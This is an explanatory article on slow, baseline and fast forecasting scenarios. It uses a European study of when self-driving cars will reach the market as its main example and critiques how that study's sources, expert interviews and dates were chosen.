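# Slow, Baseline and Fast Scenarios in Forecasting Technology Adoption

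## What are slow, baseline and fast scenarios?

Slow, baseline and fast scenarios are three alternative accounts of how quickly a technology will come into use. Analysts publish them when estimates of its arrival differ too widely to support a single date. They are also called low, medium and high, or pessimistic, central and optimistic, but they almost always consist of a later path, a middle one and an earlier one.

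*Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates when "Level 4" cars, which drive themselves within set conditions, could reach 1% of new registrations in the EU and the UK. The estimated dates are 2040 in the slow scenario, 2035 in the baseline and 2030 in the fast one. They are based on 28 published sources and interviews with seven experts.

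Duboz and colleagues give a short story for each date. In the slow scenario, companies invest little in research, national laws are incompatible, and buyers distrust the cars. In the baseline, the law keeps up with the technology, and good experience with less automated cars builds trust. The fast scenario adds heavy investment and subsidies. They give no probabilities for the scenarios, so a reader cannot tell whether they think 2030 has a one-in-three or a one-in-fifty chance.

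### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and sensitivity tests

People use these four words loosely, so an invented example helps distinguish them. Suppose that in 2026 driverless tractors make up 0.125% of new tractors sold in some country, and an analyst wants to know when their share will reach 1%.

A forecast is a statement of what the analyst expects to happen, such as that driverless tractors will reach 1% of sales in 2033. Anyone can later check how accurate it was.

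A projection works out what follows from an assumption. If the share doubles every two years, three doublings take it from 0.125% to 1% by 2032. That arithmetic holds whatever happens on farms, so only the assumption can turn out wrong. Resources for the Future's *Scientific Design for a Crystal Ball*, an account of a large American study of natural resources, says the assumptions "always determine the result".

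A sensitivity test changes one input and keeps the others fixed. A doubling every year changes the answer to 2029, and a doubling every three years changes it to 2035.

A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, with several things changing together for reasons the analyst states. For example, farm wages rise, so large farms look for machines. The government lets driverless tractors cross public roads, dealers train mechanics to repair them, and adoption doubles every year, reaching 1% in 2029. The analyst may or may not assign a probability to this scenario.

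The scenario and one of the sensitivity tests now give the same year, so they would look the same on a chart. An analyst could label 2029, 2032 and 2035 "fast", "baseline" and "slow" without thinking about wages or road law. Pierre Wack, who made scenarios famous at the oil company Shell, objected to this because a single variable never moves alone in the real world, according to Futurescreening's (2015) summary of research on his papers.

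The baseline is the central scenario, which may or may not be the author's best estimate. Here the baseline date is 2032, but the analyst expects some delay and forecasts 2033.

### Arrival and adoption

An arrival date is the year in which a technology passes a stated threshold, and the choice of threshold can matter more than any disagreement about the technology. *Scenarios of automated driving based on a switchboard for driving forces* (Snelder, de Clercq and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Californian commission allowed two companies to run Level 4 cars commercially, day and night, on all the roads of San Francisco in August 2023. One of the two lost its permit that October, after an accident. If the threshold is the first commercial service, Level 4 had arrived by that August. Duboz and colleagues set the threshold at 1% of new cars in Europe, which even their fast scenario doesn't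 reach until 2030.

The adoption curve shows the share of buyers, or of the stock in use, that has the technology in each year after it arrives. Analysts who agree on the arrival date can still disagree about how fast adoption will follow. In one of the estimates that Snelder and colleagues collected, the transport analyst Todd Litman projected that Level 5 cars, which can drive themselves in any conditions, would enter the market in 2030. They would reach 18% in 2040, 43% in 2060 and 90% only in 2080.

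Percentages like these are ambiguous unless the author specifies whether they refer to the sales share, which is the technology's share of new vehicles sold in a year, or the fleet share, which is its share of all vehicles on the road. Suppose the country in the example buys 100,000 tractors a year and has 1.5 million at work. When driverless tractors reach 1% of sales, farmers buy 1,000 of them, less than 0.1% of the fleet. If the sales share then rises by five points a year, ten years later just over half of new tractors are driverless, but the fleet share is only about 19%. Duboz and colleagues use sales shares. Someone studying congestion or accidents needs the fleet share, which lags well behind.

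### Which cars count

The levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineers' association. Up to Level 2 the car only assists a human driver. From Level 3 upward the system does all the driving while someone has it switched on, which includes steering, braking and watching the road. The European study's final dates for the three upper levels are these:

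| Level | What the car does | Slow | Baseline | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Drives itself in set conditions, but a person must take over on request | 2030 | 2025 | Before 2025 |
| 4 | Drives itself in set conditions and copes even if nobody takes over | 2040 | 2035 | 2030 |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a human driver could | After 2050 | 2045 | 2035 |

The technical name for the "set conditions" is the operational design domain. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature that might work only in motorway traffic jams and another that might work only in a particular neighbourhood in good weather. Time of day can also be a limit. Level 4 therefore ranges from a car that lets its owner sleep through a traffic jam to a taxi that handles nearly all of a city, and there is no reason for these to arrive together. SAE's own summary, *Automated Driving*,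 says that the levels "imply no particular order of market introduction".

In their method section, Duboz and colleagues describe both Level 4 and Level 5 as driving "under all conditions", but under the SAE standard this is true only of Level 5. Their baseline date of 2035 therefore leaves unclear whether a Level 4 car bought that year could drive itself only on motorways or almost everywhere.

### Percentiles

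Three dates are a thin description of uncertainty. A fuller one is a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of probability over all the years in which the event might happen. The tractor analyst might do it like this:

| By the end of | Probability that driverless tractors have reached 1% of sales |
|---|---|
| 2029 | 10% |
| 2031 | 30% |
| 2033 | 50% |
| 2037 | 70% |
| 2045 | 90% |

The remaining 10% covers every year after 2045, and also the possibility that it never happens.

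A percentile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. Here the 10th percentile (P10) is 2029, the median (P50) is 2033, and the 90th percentile (P90) is 2045. Earlier dates have lower percentiles, so the fast scenario is at the low end and the slow scenario is at the high end. The analyst sees an 80% chance that the date will fall between P10 and P90. If the same analyst published many such ranges and judged well, about 80% of outcomes would fall inside them. The share of outcomes that actually falls inside is called coverage.

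The example is deliberately lopsided, with the P10 four years before the median and the P90 twelve years after it, because a technology that is already on sale can be only a little early but very late. The European dates for Level 4 are exactly five years either side of the baseline. That may reflect the evidence fairly, but the study worked in five-year steps, which tend to produce even spacing.

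Some population projections give a range with a probability attached. The UN's 2019 projections give a median of 10.9 billion people in 2100, with a 95% interval of 9.4 to 12.7 billion, according to *World Population Prospects* (Buettner, 2020), a history by a former assistant director of the UN Population Division. Under the UN's model, there is a 5% chance that the true figure lies outside that interval. The labels "slow" and "fast" don't imply any such probability unless the author states one.

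### Where the format comes from

According to Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, scenarios as stories about the future began in the 1950s with Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Kahn laid out different paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union to convince the US Air Force that events could unfold in many ways, some much worse than others. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) described them as attempts to set out "a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to some situation. They make the analyst work through details that abstract argument skips, and they serve as artificial case histories where real ones are scarce. Kahn answered the complaint that scenarios lose touch with reality by saying that nobody was using them to predict. He also advised against considering only the most probable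 course of events, since history often takes courses that observers would have found implausible beforehand.

Wack encountered Kahn's method while working for Shell's French company. In 1970 the planners there combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, to get four scenarios. Wack (1985) recalled in *Scenarios* that these yielded only obvious and conflicting strategies. A second set, for the whole Shell group, included one scenario that continued the existing plan without surprises and others that varied oil taxes, economic growth, and demand for coal and nuclear power. The numbers were reasonable, but Shell's top managers could not use them.

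The team then asked what each oil-producing country would want. In every scenario Iran's reserves ran down quickly relative to its output, so Wack concluded that Iran would stop expanding production and push for higher prices. For Wack, the point of the exercise was to find out which apparent uncertainties were already settled. The article's introduction credits the method with preparing Shell's managers for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. Harvard Business Review (2013) later wrote that Shell's kind of planning has "never really been about predicting the future". Neither Kahn nor Wack attached probabilities to their scenarios, and planners still argue over whether they should have.

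Low, medium and high variants have a separate and older history in demography. By 1943 Warren Thompson and P. K. Whelpton, of the Scripps Foundation for Research in Population Problems, had produced their third set of estimates of the future population of the United States. According to Kiser (1944), in *Estimates of the Future Population of the United States*, they first judged the likely limits of birth and death rates in 2000, then put the medium assumption about halfway between those limits, and finally filled in the years back to 1940. Combining the assumptions gave twelve series, which ranged from 129.1 million to 198.7 million people in 2000. Thompson and Whelpton said the series were not predictions, but Kiser noticed that they gave "an implicit blessing" to the medium ones.

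Such figures also need a vintage, the year the estimate was made rather than the year it describes. Thompson and Whelpton's medium figure for 1980 was 153.0 million in the 1937 vintage and 160.9 million in the 1943 vintage. According to Buettner, the UN's projection of world population in 1980 rose from 3.3 billion in 1951 to 4.2 billion in 1957, largely because better data became available. Similarly, the vintage of the European dates for self-driving cars is partly 2023, when the researchers held their interviews.

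The UN has used low, medium and high variants since its first projections, and defined them most clearly in *World Population Prospects as Assessed in 1963* (1966). The medium variant is the trend that looks most plausible, while the high and low variants bound a "zone of greatest plausibility". Outcomes outside that zone are "by no means impossible", since the demographers made no allowance for world wars or medical breakthroughs. They let the zone widen with time, and moved the medium variant off centre where a large error seemed more likely in one direction than the other.

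Energy forecasters adopted the scheme along with the population figures. For its 1963 study of whether the United States would run short of raw materials, the research institute Resources for the Future projected almost everything at three levels, from population to fuels and metals. If even the low projection of demand strained the supply of a resource, trouble was nearly certain, and if the high projection did not, there was probably no problem. The institute called all three levels reasonable and the middle one most likely. Its magazine issue on the results cited only the medium projections unless it said otherwise.

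The three-speed scenarios for new technologies come from this second line. They vary the pace of one thing and place the outer paths around a central one, which readers take as the likely course. They borrow the use of stories from Kahn and Wack, who reasoned from events to outcomes. In the European study, however, Duboz and colleagues wrote their descriptions after they had a preliminary set of dates. Investment, law and public trust also move together in the stories, all poor in the slow scenario and all good in the fast one. An earlier Dutch study, which Snelder and colleagues describe, crossed technology with policy instead, so it could include a future in which the cars work but the government restricts them, which has no obvious place on a scale from slow to fast.

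Wack called scenarios that merely put figures on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel, "first-generation" scenarios, and thought they were no help to people with decisions to make. Scenarios that put Level 4 in 2030 or 2040 fit that description fairly well. But Duboz and colleagues only wanted to estimate what building the technology would add to the European economy by 2050, and they needed numbers for the calculation. Their estimates were about €950 billion in the slow scenario, €1.5 trillion in the baseline and €2.6 trillion in the fast one.

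## Why do expert sources disagree about arrival dates?

Experts who give different dates for the arrival of self-driving cars are often predicting different events. One means the year when engineers will get such a car to work, and another means the year when most cars on the road will be self-driving. They also write about different countries and in different years. Some have a financial interest in the answer, and many only repeat a date they read elsewhere. If an analyst builds slow, baseline and fast scenarios directly from these estimates, the gap between slow and fast may reflect these differences among the sources more than real uncertainty about the technology.

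In *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues (2023) reviewed predictions of when automated passenger cars would arrive in the United States or worldwide. They searched four databases and got 2,421 results. After discarding papers on other subjects, such as underwater vehicles, they read 633 in full and found 100 that contained a prediction. Most of the 100 had taken it from another source. The reviewers traced those citations back, removed duplicates, and found only 43 sources that made their own predictions, with 67 timelines in total.

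Of the 67 timelines, 6 concern automated highways, an older idea in which equipment in the road does part of the driving. Of the other 61, 8 give the year when the technology will be ready, 27 give the year when people will be able to buy or use it, and 26 give the share of the market it will have by a certain year.

The published sources predicted a median wait of 6 years until arrival, counting readiness and sale dates together. This figure is on the short side because the reviewers used the early end of any range a source gave. Seven of the sale dates also had a late end, and the median wait for those was 10 years.

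The reviewers also collected 36 predictions by companies from newspapers and press releases, and the median wait was 4 years. This figure is less reliable because the search was not systematic. Companies had made too many predictions for that, so the reviewers looked for those of the major developers in the United States and warned that the sample might be biased. The bias is probably towards early dates, because a reporter is more likely to quote a chief executive who names a near date than one who won't name any.

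By September 2022, nobody in industry or outside it had met a predicted date for mass deployment. The reviewers marked 23 of the 36 company predictions as missed, six of them by Tesla. But their finding covers only part of the published work, because none of the 26 market-share timelines could have failed by 2022. Of those timelines, 23 start in 2028 or later, and the other three are ranges that run to 2035 or 2050. The misses were all among the dates for readiness and sale.

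### Different events under one name

Predicted arrival dates depend more on the event being forecast than on which experts make the forecast. In the published sources, the median predicted wait until people could buy or use a car was 5 years for Level 4 and 13 years for Level 5. This eight-year difference is four times the gap between researchers and companies. It may also explain part of that gap, since eight of the 27 published sale dates are for Level 5, while only two of the 36 company predictions name Level 5 alone. For Level 4, the published median is within a year of the companies' figure.

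Even for a single level of automation, "arrival" can refer to several events. In 2018, Barkenbus expected Level 4 taxis between 2018 and 2021. Waymo started a driverless taxi service in Phoenix in 2020, so the forecast was right if arrival means the first service to carry passengers, but wrong if it means mass deployment.

The same problem can arise within one document. In 2020 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a brief on automated driving and jobs. Agrawal and colleagues list it as predicting Level 4 taxis in 2025. Roads & Bridges (2020), a trade magazine, covered it under the headline *MIT: New study says fully autonomous 10 years away*. The two dates are compatible, because the MIT researchers expected fully automated driving to stay within limited regions and climates for at least a decade. But someone collecting dates from both sources would record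 the brief as two forecasts that disagree by five years or more.

A phrase such as "enter the market" is also ambiguous. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reported in *Innovation Highway* (2023) that most analysts expected Level 4 and 5 vehicles to enter the market within the next decade. Waymo and Cruise already had permits to charge for robotaxi rides in parts of San Francisco, so the analysts presumably meant cars that people can buy.

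Combining estimates of different events can also produce nonsensical results. In the published estimates for Level 4, the median time until the cars go on sale is 5 years, but the median time until the technology is ready is 6.5. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that cautious authors estimated readiness and declined to guess when sales would start. However, both readiness dates come from one 2016 article by the Boston Consulting Group, so the odd result may only mean that one team was more cautious than the rest.

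Market-share estimates also differ in their units. The think tank RethinkX predicted in 2017 that Level 5 vehicles would account for 95% of use by 2031. In 2020, Ksenofontov and Milyakin estimated that they would make up 2% to 22% of the fleet in 2045. A shared taxi covers far more distance than a private car, so a small part of the fleet can do much of the driving. This explains some of the gap between the two estimates, but surely not all of it.

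One remedy is to ask narrower questions. Austroads, which advises the road agencies of Australia and New Zealand, found the SAE levels too broad to forecast, especially Level 4. It therefore described each technology more specifically, based on the products it expected manufacturers to release. Underwood had taken a similar approach in *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems* (2014), using a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The panel, mostly from the car industry, expected automated motorway driving and shuttles in pedestrian zones within five years, high automation in cities in about ten, and an automated taxi in at least fifteen. Its members agreed much less on the date for cities.

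The experts in Underwood's survey expected automated taxis to arrive last, whereas industry experts now expect taxis to be the first commercial use of Level 4 automation. The earlier panel was forecasting a taxi that would be harder to build, one that could go to most places with nobody on board.

### Different regions

Agrawal and colleagues left out predictions for single countries other than the United States because rules differ so much between countries. Rules also differ within the United States, where only 19 states had passed laws on testing automated vehicles by July 2022.

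A prediction for the whole world is the hardest kind to interpret because it could refer to the first country or the last. McKinsey's *Where to next?*, an article on the consulting firm's 2025 survey of industry experts, reports more than 450,000 commercial robotaxi rides a week in the United States and more than 250,000 in China. Europe had only pilot projects, about 35 of them. The experts expected robotaxis to take three to seven years to spread to all regions. McKinsey gave several likely reasons for the lead of the United States and China, including faster development, easier access to funding, friendlier regulators and streets that are simpler to drive than crowded city centres.

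An American's forecast of robotaxis in 2025 and a European's forecast of 2032 could both come true if each is about the forecaster's own region. Duboz and colleagues' European baseline, in which Level 4 cars reach 1% of new registrations in 2035, is also consistent with the taxis already running in San Francisco, because it concerns a different region and a different event.

### Commercial interest

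People with something to sell have produced some of the least accurate dates. In January 2016 Elon Musk predicted that a Tesla would be able to drive itself from New York to Los Angeles by 2018. In 2014 Chris Urmson, an expert in self-driving cars, said his son would never need a driving licence because the cars would be everywhere by 2019, when the boy reached driving age. In 2019 Urmson, by then running the self-driving company Aurora, spoke of perhaps thousands of automated vehicles on the road by 2024.

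Agrawal and colleagues offer two explanations for why companies give earlier dates than researchers. The first is that companies have a financial reason for optimism, whether or not they are aware of it. The second is that researchers and public agencies lack current data on technical progress and reason from the spread of earlier inventions, which may be a poor guide. An analyst should discount the companies' dates if financial interest is distorting them, but give them extra weight if the companies know more.

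Companies had missed nearly every date that had come due, which gives little support to the idea that they know more. But the researchers had no successes at mass deployment to compare with that record. Company insiders also disagree with one another. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, said in 2018 that a car able to drive in all conditions would never exist, and the robotaxi developer Zoox said in 2022 that the necessary technology was 20 to 30 years away. In 2021, according to McKinsey's *What's next for autonomous vehicles?*, respondents from start-ups expected earlier dates than those from established companies. This might be because start-ups depend more on persuading investors, though they may also attract people who already believe in the technology.

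### Vintage, and dates that keep slipping

The age of an estimate matters because predicted arrival dates tend to change. The technology researcher Jameson Wetmore has remarked that at any time in the previous fifty years, somebody was predicting that self-driving cars would arrive in twenty years. If a new estimate disagrees with one from five years earlier, the experts may have changed their minds.

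McKinsey's three surveys show this happening. The first, in 2021, covered 75 executives from car, transport and software companies. McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* describes the second, from the summer of 2023, and the third followed in 2025. The dates for two uses of the technology were as follows:

| Survey | Robotaxis at large scale | Years away | Driverless trucks | Years away |
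|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2026 or later | 5 or more | 2026 or later | 5 or more |
| 2023 | 2029 | 6 | 2031 | 8 |
| 2025 | 2030 | 5 | 2032 | 7 |

The truck dates are not quite comparable, because the 2021 question was about trucks that shuttle between depots next to a highway, which is easier than driving a full journey.

Between the 2021 and 2023 surveys, about two years apart, the experts' expected arrival dates slipped by two to three years on average, so arrival was as far away as before, or further. Between the 2023 and 2025 surveys, also about two years apart, the average slip was one to two years. The date for robotaxis slipped by one year, so their expected arrival was about a year closer than before. The date for private cars that can drive themselves in cities moved from 2030 to 2032, so it was as far off as before.

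Two surveys are far too few to support a projection that the robotaxi date will keep slipping by one year for every two that pass, which would put large-scale service around 2035 instead of 2030. Robotaxi companies were also expanding their services while the dates slipped, so the delays don't mean the technology had stalled.

McKinsey's own articles give different versions of one of these dates. Its article on the 2023 survey reported that robotaxis would be available at large scale "by 2030", but its article on the 2025 survey gives 2030 as the new date and 2029 as the old one. McKinsey doesn't explain the difference, but "by 2030" probably meant before 2030 began, which makes it the same as 2029. The truck dates differ in a similar way. The earlier article gives 2028 to 2031, while the later one gives only 2031, the end of that range. A reader who compared the 2030 in each article would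 conclude that the robotaxi date hadn't slipped, so it is safer to take both the old and new dates from the later article, which gives them together.

The experts' reasons changed along with their dates. In 2021 and 2023 about 60% of respondents saw regulation as the main bottleneck, while the share who named technology rose from 26% to 32%. By 2025 the top bottleneck was high costs. Estimates of the investment needed to reach a first commercial launch rose by 30% to 100% between the first two surveys, depending on the use, and the estimates for trucks rose by another 50% to 60% in the third. The respondents seem to have learned what the work involved by doing it. They also became less sure that the mass market for private cars would move to Level 3 or higher, which 52% expected in 2023 and only 39% in 2025.

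Some of the slippage may come from differences in who answered each survey. The experts expect most uses to reach China and the United States well before Europe, and some respondents may give dates for their own region. If the mix of regions differed between surveys, the average date could shift without anybody changing their mind.

### One estimate that looks like several

Counting articles greatly overstates agreement when most of them repeat a prediction from the same source. Suppose ten reports give a date for driverless tractors. Eight give 2030, all citing the same survey. The other two give 2040 and 2045, each based on its own research. The ten reports average between 2032 and 2033, but the three separate estimates average 2038.

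Borrowing a prediction also hides its age. An article published in 2021 that repeats a prediction from 2016 looks like new evidence, but it may be five years out of date. Agrawal and colleagues avoided this by going back to the original source, which led them to include work their database search had missed.

Collections of estimates also overlap. Todd Litman's date of 2030 for Level 5 cars is both in Agrawal's list and among the estimates that Snelder and colleagues gathered for their Dutch study, so merging the two collections would count it twice. One source can also supply several timelines. Agrawal's list includes three from Litman, with dates of 2025, 2030 and 2050, and estimates from one person are usually not independent of each other.

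### Making estimates comparable

An analyst can remove much of the apparent disagreement before choosing any scenario dates. The steps are simple, though tedious:

1. Fix the event. Write down the level of automation, where the vehicle can drive, whether people buy it or ride in it, and the threshold, such as the first paying passenger or 1% of new cars. Set aside estimates of anything else.
2. Fix the region, and treat a worldwide date as unusable unless the author explains whether it refers to the first countries or to all of them.
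3. Fix the vintage by comparing estimates from about the same year. Older ones are still useful for seeing how fast the dates slip.
4. Trace each date to the person who first estimated it, and use that person's year.
5. Drop the duplicates, including older editions of the same forecast.
6. Record what the forecaster stood to gain, and look at the results with and without the interested parties.

Of the 67 timelines, seven concern the sale of Level 4 vehicles, and four of those forecast when the public would be able to use Level 4 taxis. Townsend, in 2014, expected them in 2020. Barkenbus's 2018 forecast gave a range ending in 2021. In 2020, Goodison and colleagues at the RAND Corporation expected them in 2024, and the MIT researchers expected them in 2025. These last two forecasts, made in the same year about the same event and region, differ by only one year.

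Company predictions from 2019 could go next to these, with a note of who made them. Aurora expected to have taxis with safety drivers on the road in 2024, and Tesla expected driverless ones in 2020. Aurora had as much commercial interest as Tesla, yet its date is the same as RAND's, so it's better to record a source's interest than to exclude every source that has one.

Sorting the estimates this way leaves very few. Agreement between two estimates is weak evidence, especially since RAND and MIT may have relied on the same news. An analyst will be tempted to loosen the definitions to get a longer list, but that would again mix estimates of different things.

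Sorting also doesn't improve the quality of the estimates that remain. *Realistic timing estimates for automated vehicle implementation* (Kuciemba, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2023), published as NCHRP Research Report 1049, addresses that problem for American transport agencies. According to its publisher, the Transportation Research Board, most of the literature assumes that automated vehicles will become dominant and moves on to their effects, with little research to support the assumption. The Board also says that the quality of the forecasting and the types of assumptions "vary widely". The report therefore offers agencies a framework for decisions about automation, along with assumptions and tools that should work for an agency of any size or location.

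A study may include an arrival year only because its calculation required one. Agrawal's list includes an article about downtown parking and another about the American insurance industry. Both may contain careful forecasts, but a date for driverless cars from a paper about parking is worth checking before it goes into an average.

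## How did one European study choose its three sets of dates?

Duboz and colleagues collected published estimates, drew up a preliminary table of dates, interviewed seven experts, and then revised one of the table's nine entries. The final dates therefore depend mostly on how the researchers read the literature, whose estimates are hard to compare because they cover different events and regions and were made at different times. The researchers published much of their working, so readers can see which dates are well supported.

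### The literature search

The researchers searched Scopus, a database of journal articles, and Google Scholar for academic papers, and used an ordinary Google search for everything else. They paired "automated vehicles" or "autonomous vehicles" with phrases such as "year of market introduction", and kept 28 sources after checking abstracts and then full texts. They count 11 academic papers, 9 reports and 8 media articles, but the labels in their list add up to 12, 9 and 7. "Media article" is a loose label, since five of the seven in the list come from consulting or market research firms, including two from McKinsey.

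Only 19 of the study's 28 sources cover dates, because the study also needed costs. The other nine cover costs or adoption rates and give no date for the technology's arrival. One of the 19, the review by Agrawal and colleagues, includes an article on downtown parking that Duboz and colleagues also list separately.

The most optimistic of the 19 put Level 4 cars on the market by 2025 and Level 5 cars by the mid-2030s. The most sceptical authors thought Level 5 unlikely before 2050. Duboz and colleagues noticed that studies from before 2019 were more optimistic than later ones. To cover the disagreement they drew up three dates for each level to reach 1% of new cars. Only the baseline for Level 5 changed after the interviews:

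| Level | Slow | Baseline before interviews | Baseline after interviews | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2030 | 2025 | 2025 | Before 2025 |
| 4 | 2040 | 2035 | 2035 | 2030 |
| 5 | After 2050 | 2040 | 2045 | 2035 |

The researchers didn't explain why they used five-year steps. With steps that wide, an estimate of 2032 has to be rounded to 2030 or 2035, and scenarios with different dates must be at least five years apart.

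### Sorting the sources into three groups

In an appendix, Duboz and colleagues sort 14 of the 19 sources into slow, baseline and fast groups of five, with one source in two groups. Their summaries of what each group expected come down to this:

| Group | Years of publication | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2020, 2021, 2021, 2021, 2023 | Motorway driving available in 2035; 1% in 2040 (Level 4 or 5); a distant goal | A distant goal; no launch in the near term |
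| Baseline | 2015, 2019, 2020, 2021, 2023 | Available in the 2020s; towards 2030; on sale by 2030 and half of new vehicles by 2045 | After 2040; between 2040 and 2050 |
| Fast | 2015, 2018, 2019, 2022, 2023 | 2025; around 2025; mid-2020s to early 2030s; 1% in 2030; 10% in 2030 | Around 2025; 2030; mid- to late 2030s |

It isn't clear whether Duboz and colleagues took the dates from the sources or chose the dates first. They describe the appendix once as listing references "used to build the assumptions" and once as listing estimates "in line with the scenarios considered". The even split into groups of five suggests that they matched at least some of the sources to dates they had already chosen.

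No baseline source gives 2035 for Level 4. Three of them put the first Level 4 cars in the 2020s or around 2030, so the researchers may have allowed about five years between the first sale and 1% of registrations. That would be reasonable, but they don't describe such a rule.

The slow date for Level 4, 2040, closely matches only one source, a 2021 article by Quarles and colleagues on the American car fleet. The appendix lists their estimate as 1% in 2040 but doesn't specify whether this is a share of sales or of all cars on the road. If it is a share of all cars, the sales share would have reached 1% some years earlier, and 2040 would be too late a date to take from the article.

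The source in two groups is McKinsey's *Autonomous driving’s future*, a 2023 article with three scenarios of its own for new cars at Level 3 or above:

| McKinsey scenario | Share of new cars in 2030 | Share in 2035 | Group in the European study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | 4% | 17% | Slow |
| Base | 12% | 37% | None |
| Accelerated | 20% | 57% | Fast |

McKinsey offered these as alternatives, so it is fair to use one at each end of the range. But two of the appendix's 15 entries then come from a single team that was unsure, which makes the literature look more divided than it is. Leaving out McKinsey's base case also matters, because including it would probably have made the baseline earlier. Duboz and colleagues record McKinsey's accelerated case as having Level 4 at around 40% of new cars in 2035, when their own baseline has it at 1%. There was a good reason to distrust the base case,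 which assumes that carmakers meet their announced launch dates, something they have rarely done. But Duboz and colleagues don't explain why they left it out.

### The fast group's old estimates

Three of the five sources for the fast scenario date from 2015, 2018 and 2019, although Duboz and colleagues had noticed that older studies were too optimistic by later standards.

The appendix also mislabels the oldest source, *Public opinion on automated driving* (Kyriakidis, Happee and de Winter, 2015), which reported an online survey of 5,000 people in 109 countries. The appendix attributes to this "general population" median dates of 2018 for Level 3, 2025 for Level 4 and 2030 for Level 5. Those dates come from the paper's summary of earlier research, and are the median answers of 217 experts whom Steven Underwood surveyed at a 2014 symposium on automated vehicles. University of Michigan-Dearborn's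 *The road ahead* likewise describes that survey as a poll of more than 200 symposium attendees.

Kyriakidis and colleagues instead asked members of the public when most cars would be able to drive fully automatically on their country's roads. The median answer was 2030. Most cars by 2030 would be a far more optimistic forecast than 1% of new cars, and Kyriakidis and colleagues warned that their respondents didn't necessarily know how difficult the technology was to deploy. Correctly attributed, the entry draws on more expert opinion than it appears to, but it is also a year older, and its date for Level 3 had passed well before the European study began.

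The other two old sources started from earlier forecasts. Simons, Feltman and Malkin (2018), in *When Would Driverless Vehicles Make Downtown Parking Unsustainable*, reviewed 21 forecasts by practitioners to estimate how much parking central Cleveland would need in 2035. Concas, Kolpakov and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) and Alternative Fuel Vehicle (AFV) Florida Market Penetration Rate*, reviewed national forecasts to estimate how much fuel tax Florida would lose. Their report, like McKinsey's article, contains its own range, with high, medium and low cases.

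If an analyst drops all three, the fast date for Level 4 still has support. The Yano Research Institute, a Japanese market research firm, expected Level 4 to reach about 1% in 2030, which is the fast date, and McKinsey's accelerated case is even faster. The fast date for Level 5, 2035, loses all its support because neither remaining entry covers Level 5. That date comes entirely from estimates made between 2014 and 2019.

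Duboz and colleagues also use Yano's forecast that Level 3 would reach 8% of new cars in 2030, citing it in the appendix as evidence for the fast scenario. They use the same 8% as a fixed point for the baseline's adoption curve, on the grounds that it is also in the central scenario of Catapult, a British organisation. The same figure can't easily be typical of both the fast scenario and the baseline.

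Most of the sorted sources also don't focus on the countries the study covers. Six of the 14 concern the United States or one of its states or cities, including two on Minnesota and one each on Tennessee, Florida and Cleveland. Yano's forecast is global. Only Catapult's comes from a body based in a country the study covers, though some of McKinsey's figures may be European. The American estimates may well be too early for Europe, where approval for sale doesn't guarantee that a car may use the roads. The EU adopted rules in 2022 for approving fully automated vehicles, but each country's traffic law decides where they can operate. When Duboz and colleagues wrote, only Germany and France allowed companies to run commercial services with them.

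### Seven interviews

The researchers looked for experts with technical or market knowledge in the literature and through their own network, and one expert suggested another. They invited twelve, and seven agreed to talk in May and June 2023. Three worked at start-ups, and the others at a carmaker, a car industry trade association, a research organisation and a company developing electric self-driving freight transport. The study describes two of the start-ups identically, so those two experts may be colleagues. None of the seven represented a regulator, an insurer or car buyers, although the scenarios depend heavily on law and public trust.

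Each interview lasted 25 to 40 minutes and had five parts: the expert's background, the arrival dates, the draft baseline curve, the cost of the technology, and the split of that cost between hardware and software. That left perhaps five to eight minutes for dates. The interviewer took notes and sent each expert a summary to confirm or correct, a useful safeguard when there is no recording.

Asking experts to react to a draft is quick, but they may stay closer to its numbers than if they had started from nothing. This may have happened with Levels 3 and 4. Most experts accepted the draft curve for Level 3. The technology had gone on sale after 2020, and they found 2025 a reasonable entry date given the five-year steps. One thought it would not reach 1% before 2030, the date in the slow scenario.

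For Level 4, the experts' dates ran from 2030 to 2040, the same range as the fast and slow scenarios, and the researchers left all three dates unchanged. But the optimists were thinking of robotaxis, shuttles and goods vehicles around 2030. The study's registration figures imply roughly 15 million new cars a year by the late 2030s, and 1% of that is about 150,000. A few city taxi fleets would fall far short of that number, so an expert who expected them in 2030 was not endorsing the fast date.

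The researchers followed only some of the experts' advice. Four experts thought Level 2 would last longer than the draft suggested, so the researchers revised their curves to match. One expert proposed lowering the draft's 2025 share for Level 2 from about 40% to between 25% and 30%, but the researchers kept it at 39%.

### Whose view is the baseline?

The experts departed from the draft on Level 5. Five of the seven expected it to be still unavailable in 2050 and, according to the study, saw it as "utopic". One proposed 2045 as a starting year, and the study gives no date from the seventh. Duboz and colleagues then moved the baseline from 2040 to 2045.

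The median answer is after 2050, whatever the seventh expert thought. The new baseline matches the earliest date that any of the experts is reported to have given. The slow scenario, which leaves out Level 5 until after 2050, matches the majority's answer. Yet Duboz and colleagues present the slow and fast scenarios as "more extreme cases" to compare with the baseline.

The stated reason for the change is that various experts did not expect Level 5 to reach the mass market before 2045 or even later. In the interviews, "mass market" meant 10% of new cars, but the dates in the table are for 1%, which Level 5 would reach some years earlier. Most of the experts expected Level 3 to reach the mass market by 2028, three years after its baseline date of 2025 for 1%. At that pace, if Level 5 reached 10% in 2045, it would have reached 1% in about 2042, which rounds to the original 2040. The stated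 reason would therefore justify hardly any change, although what five of the experts said about 2050 would justify a much larger one.

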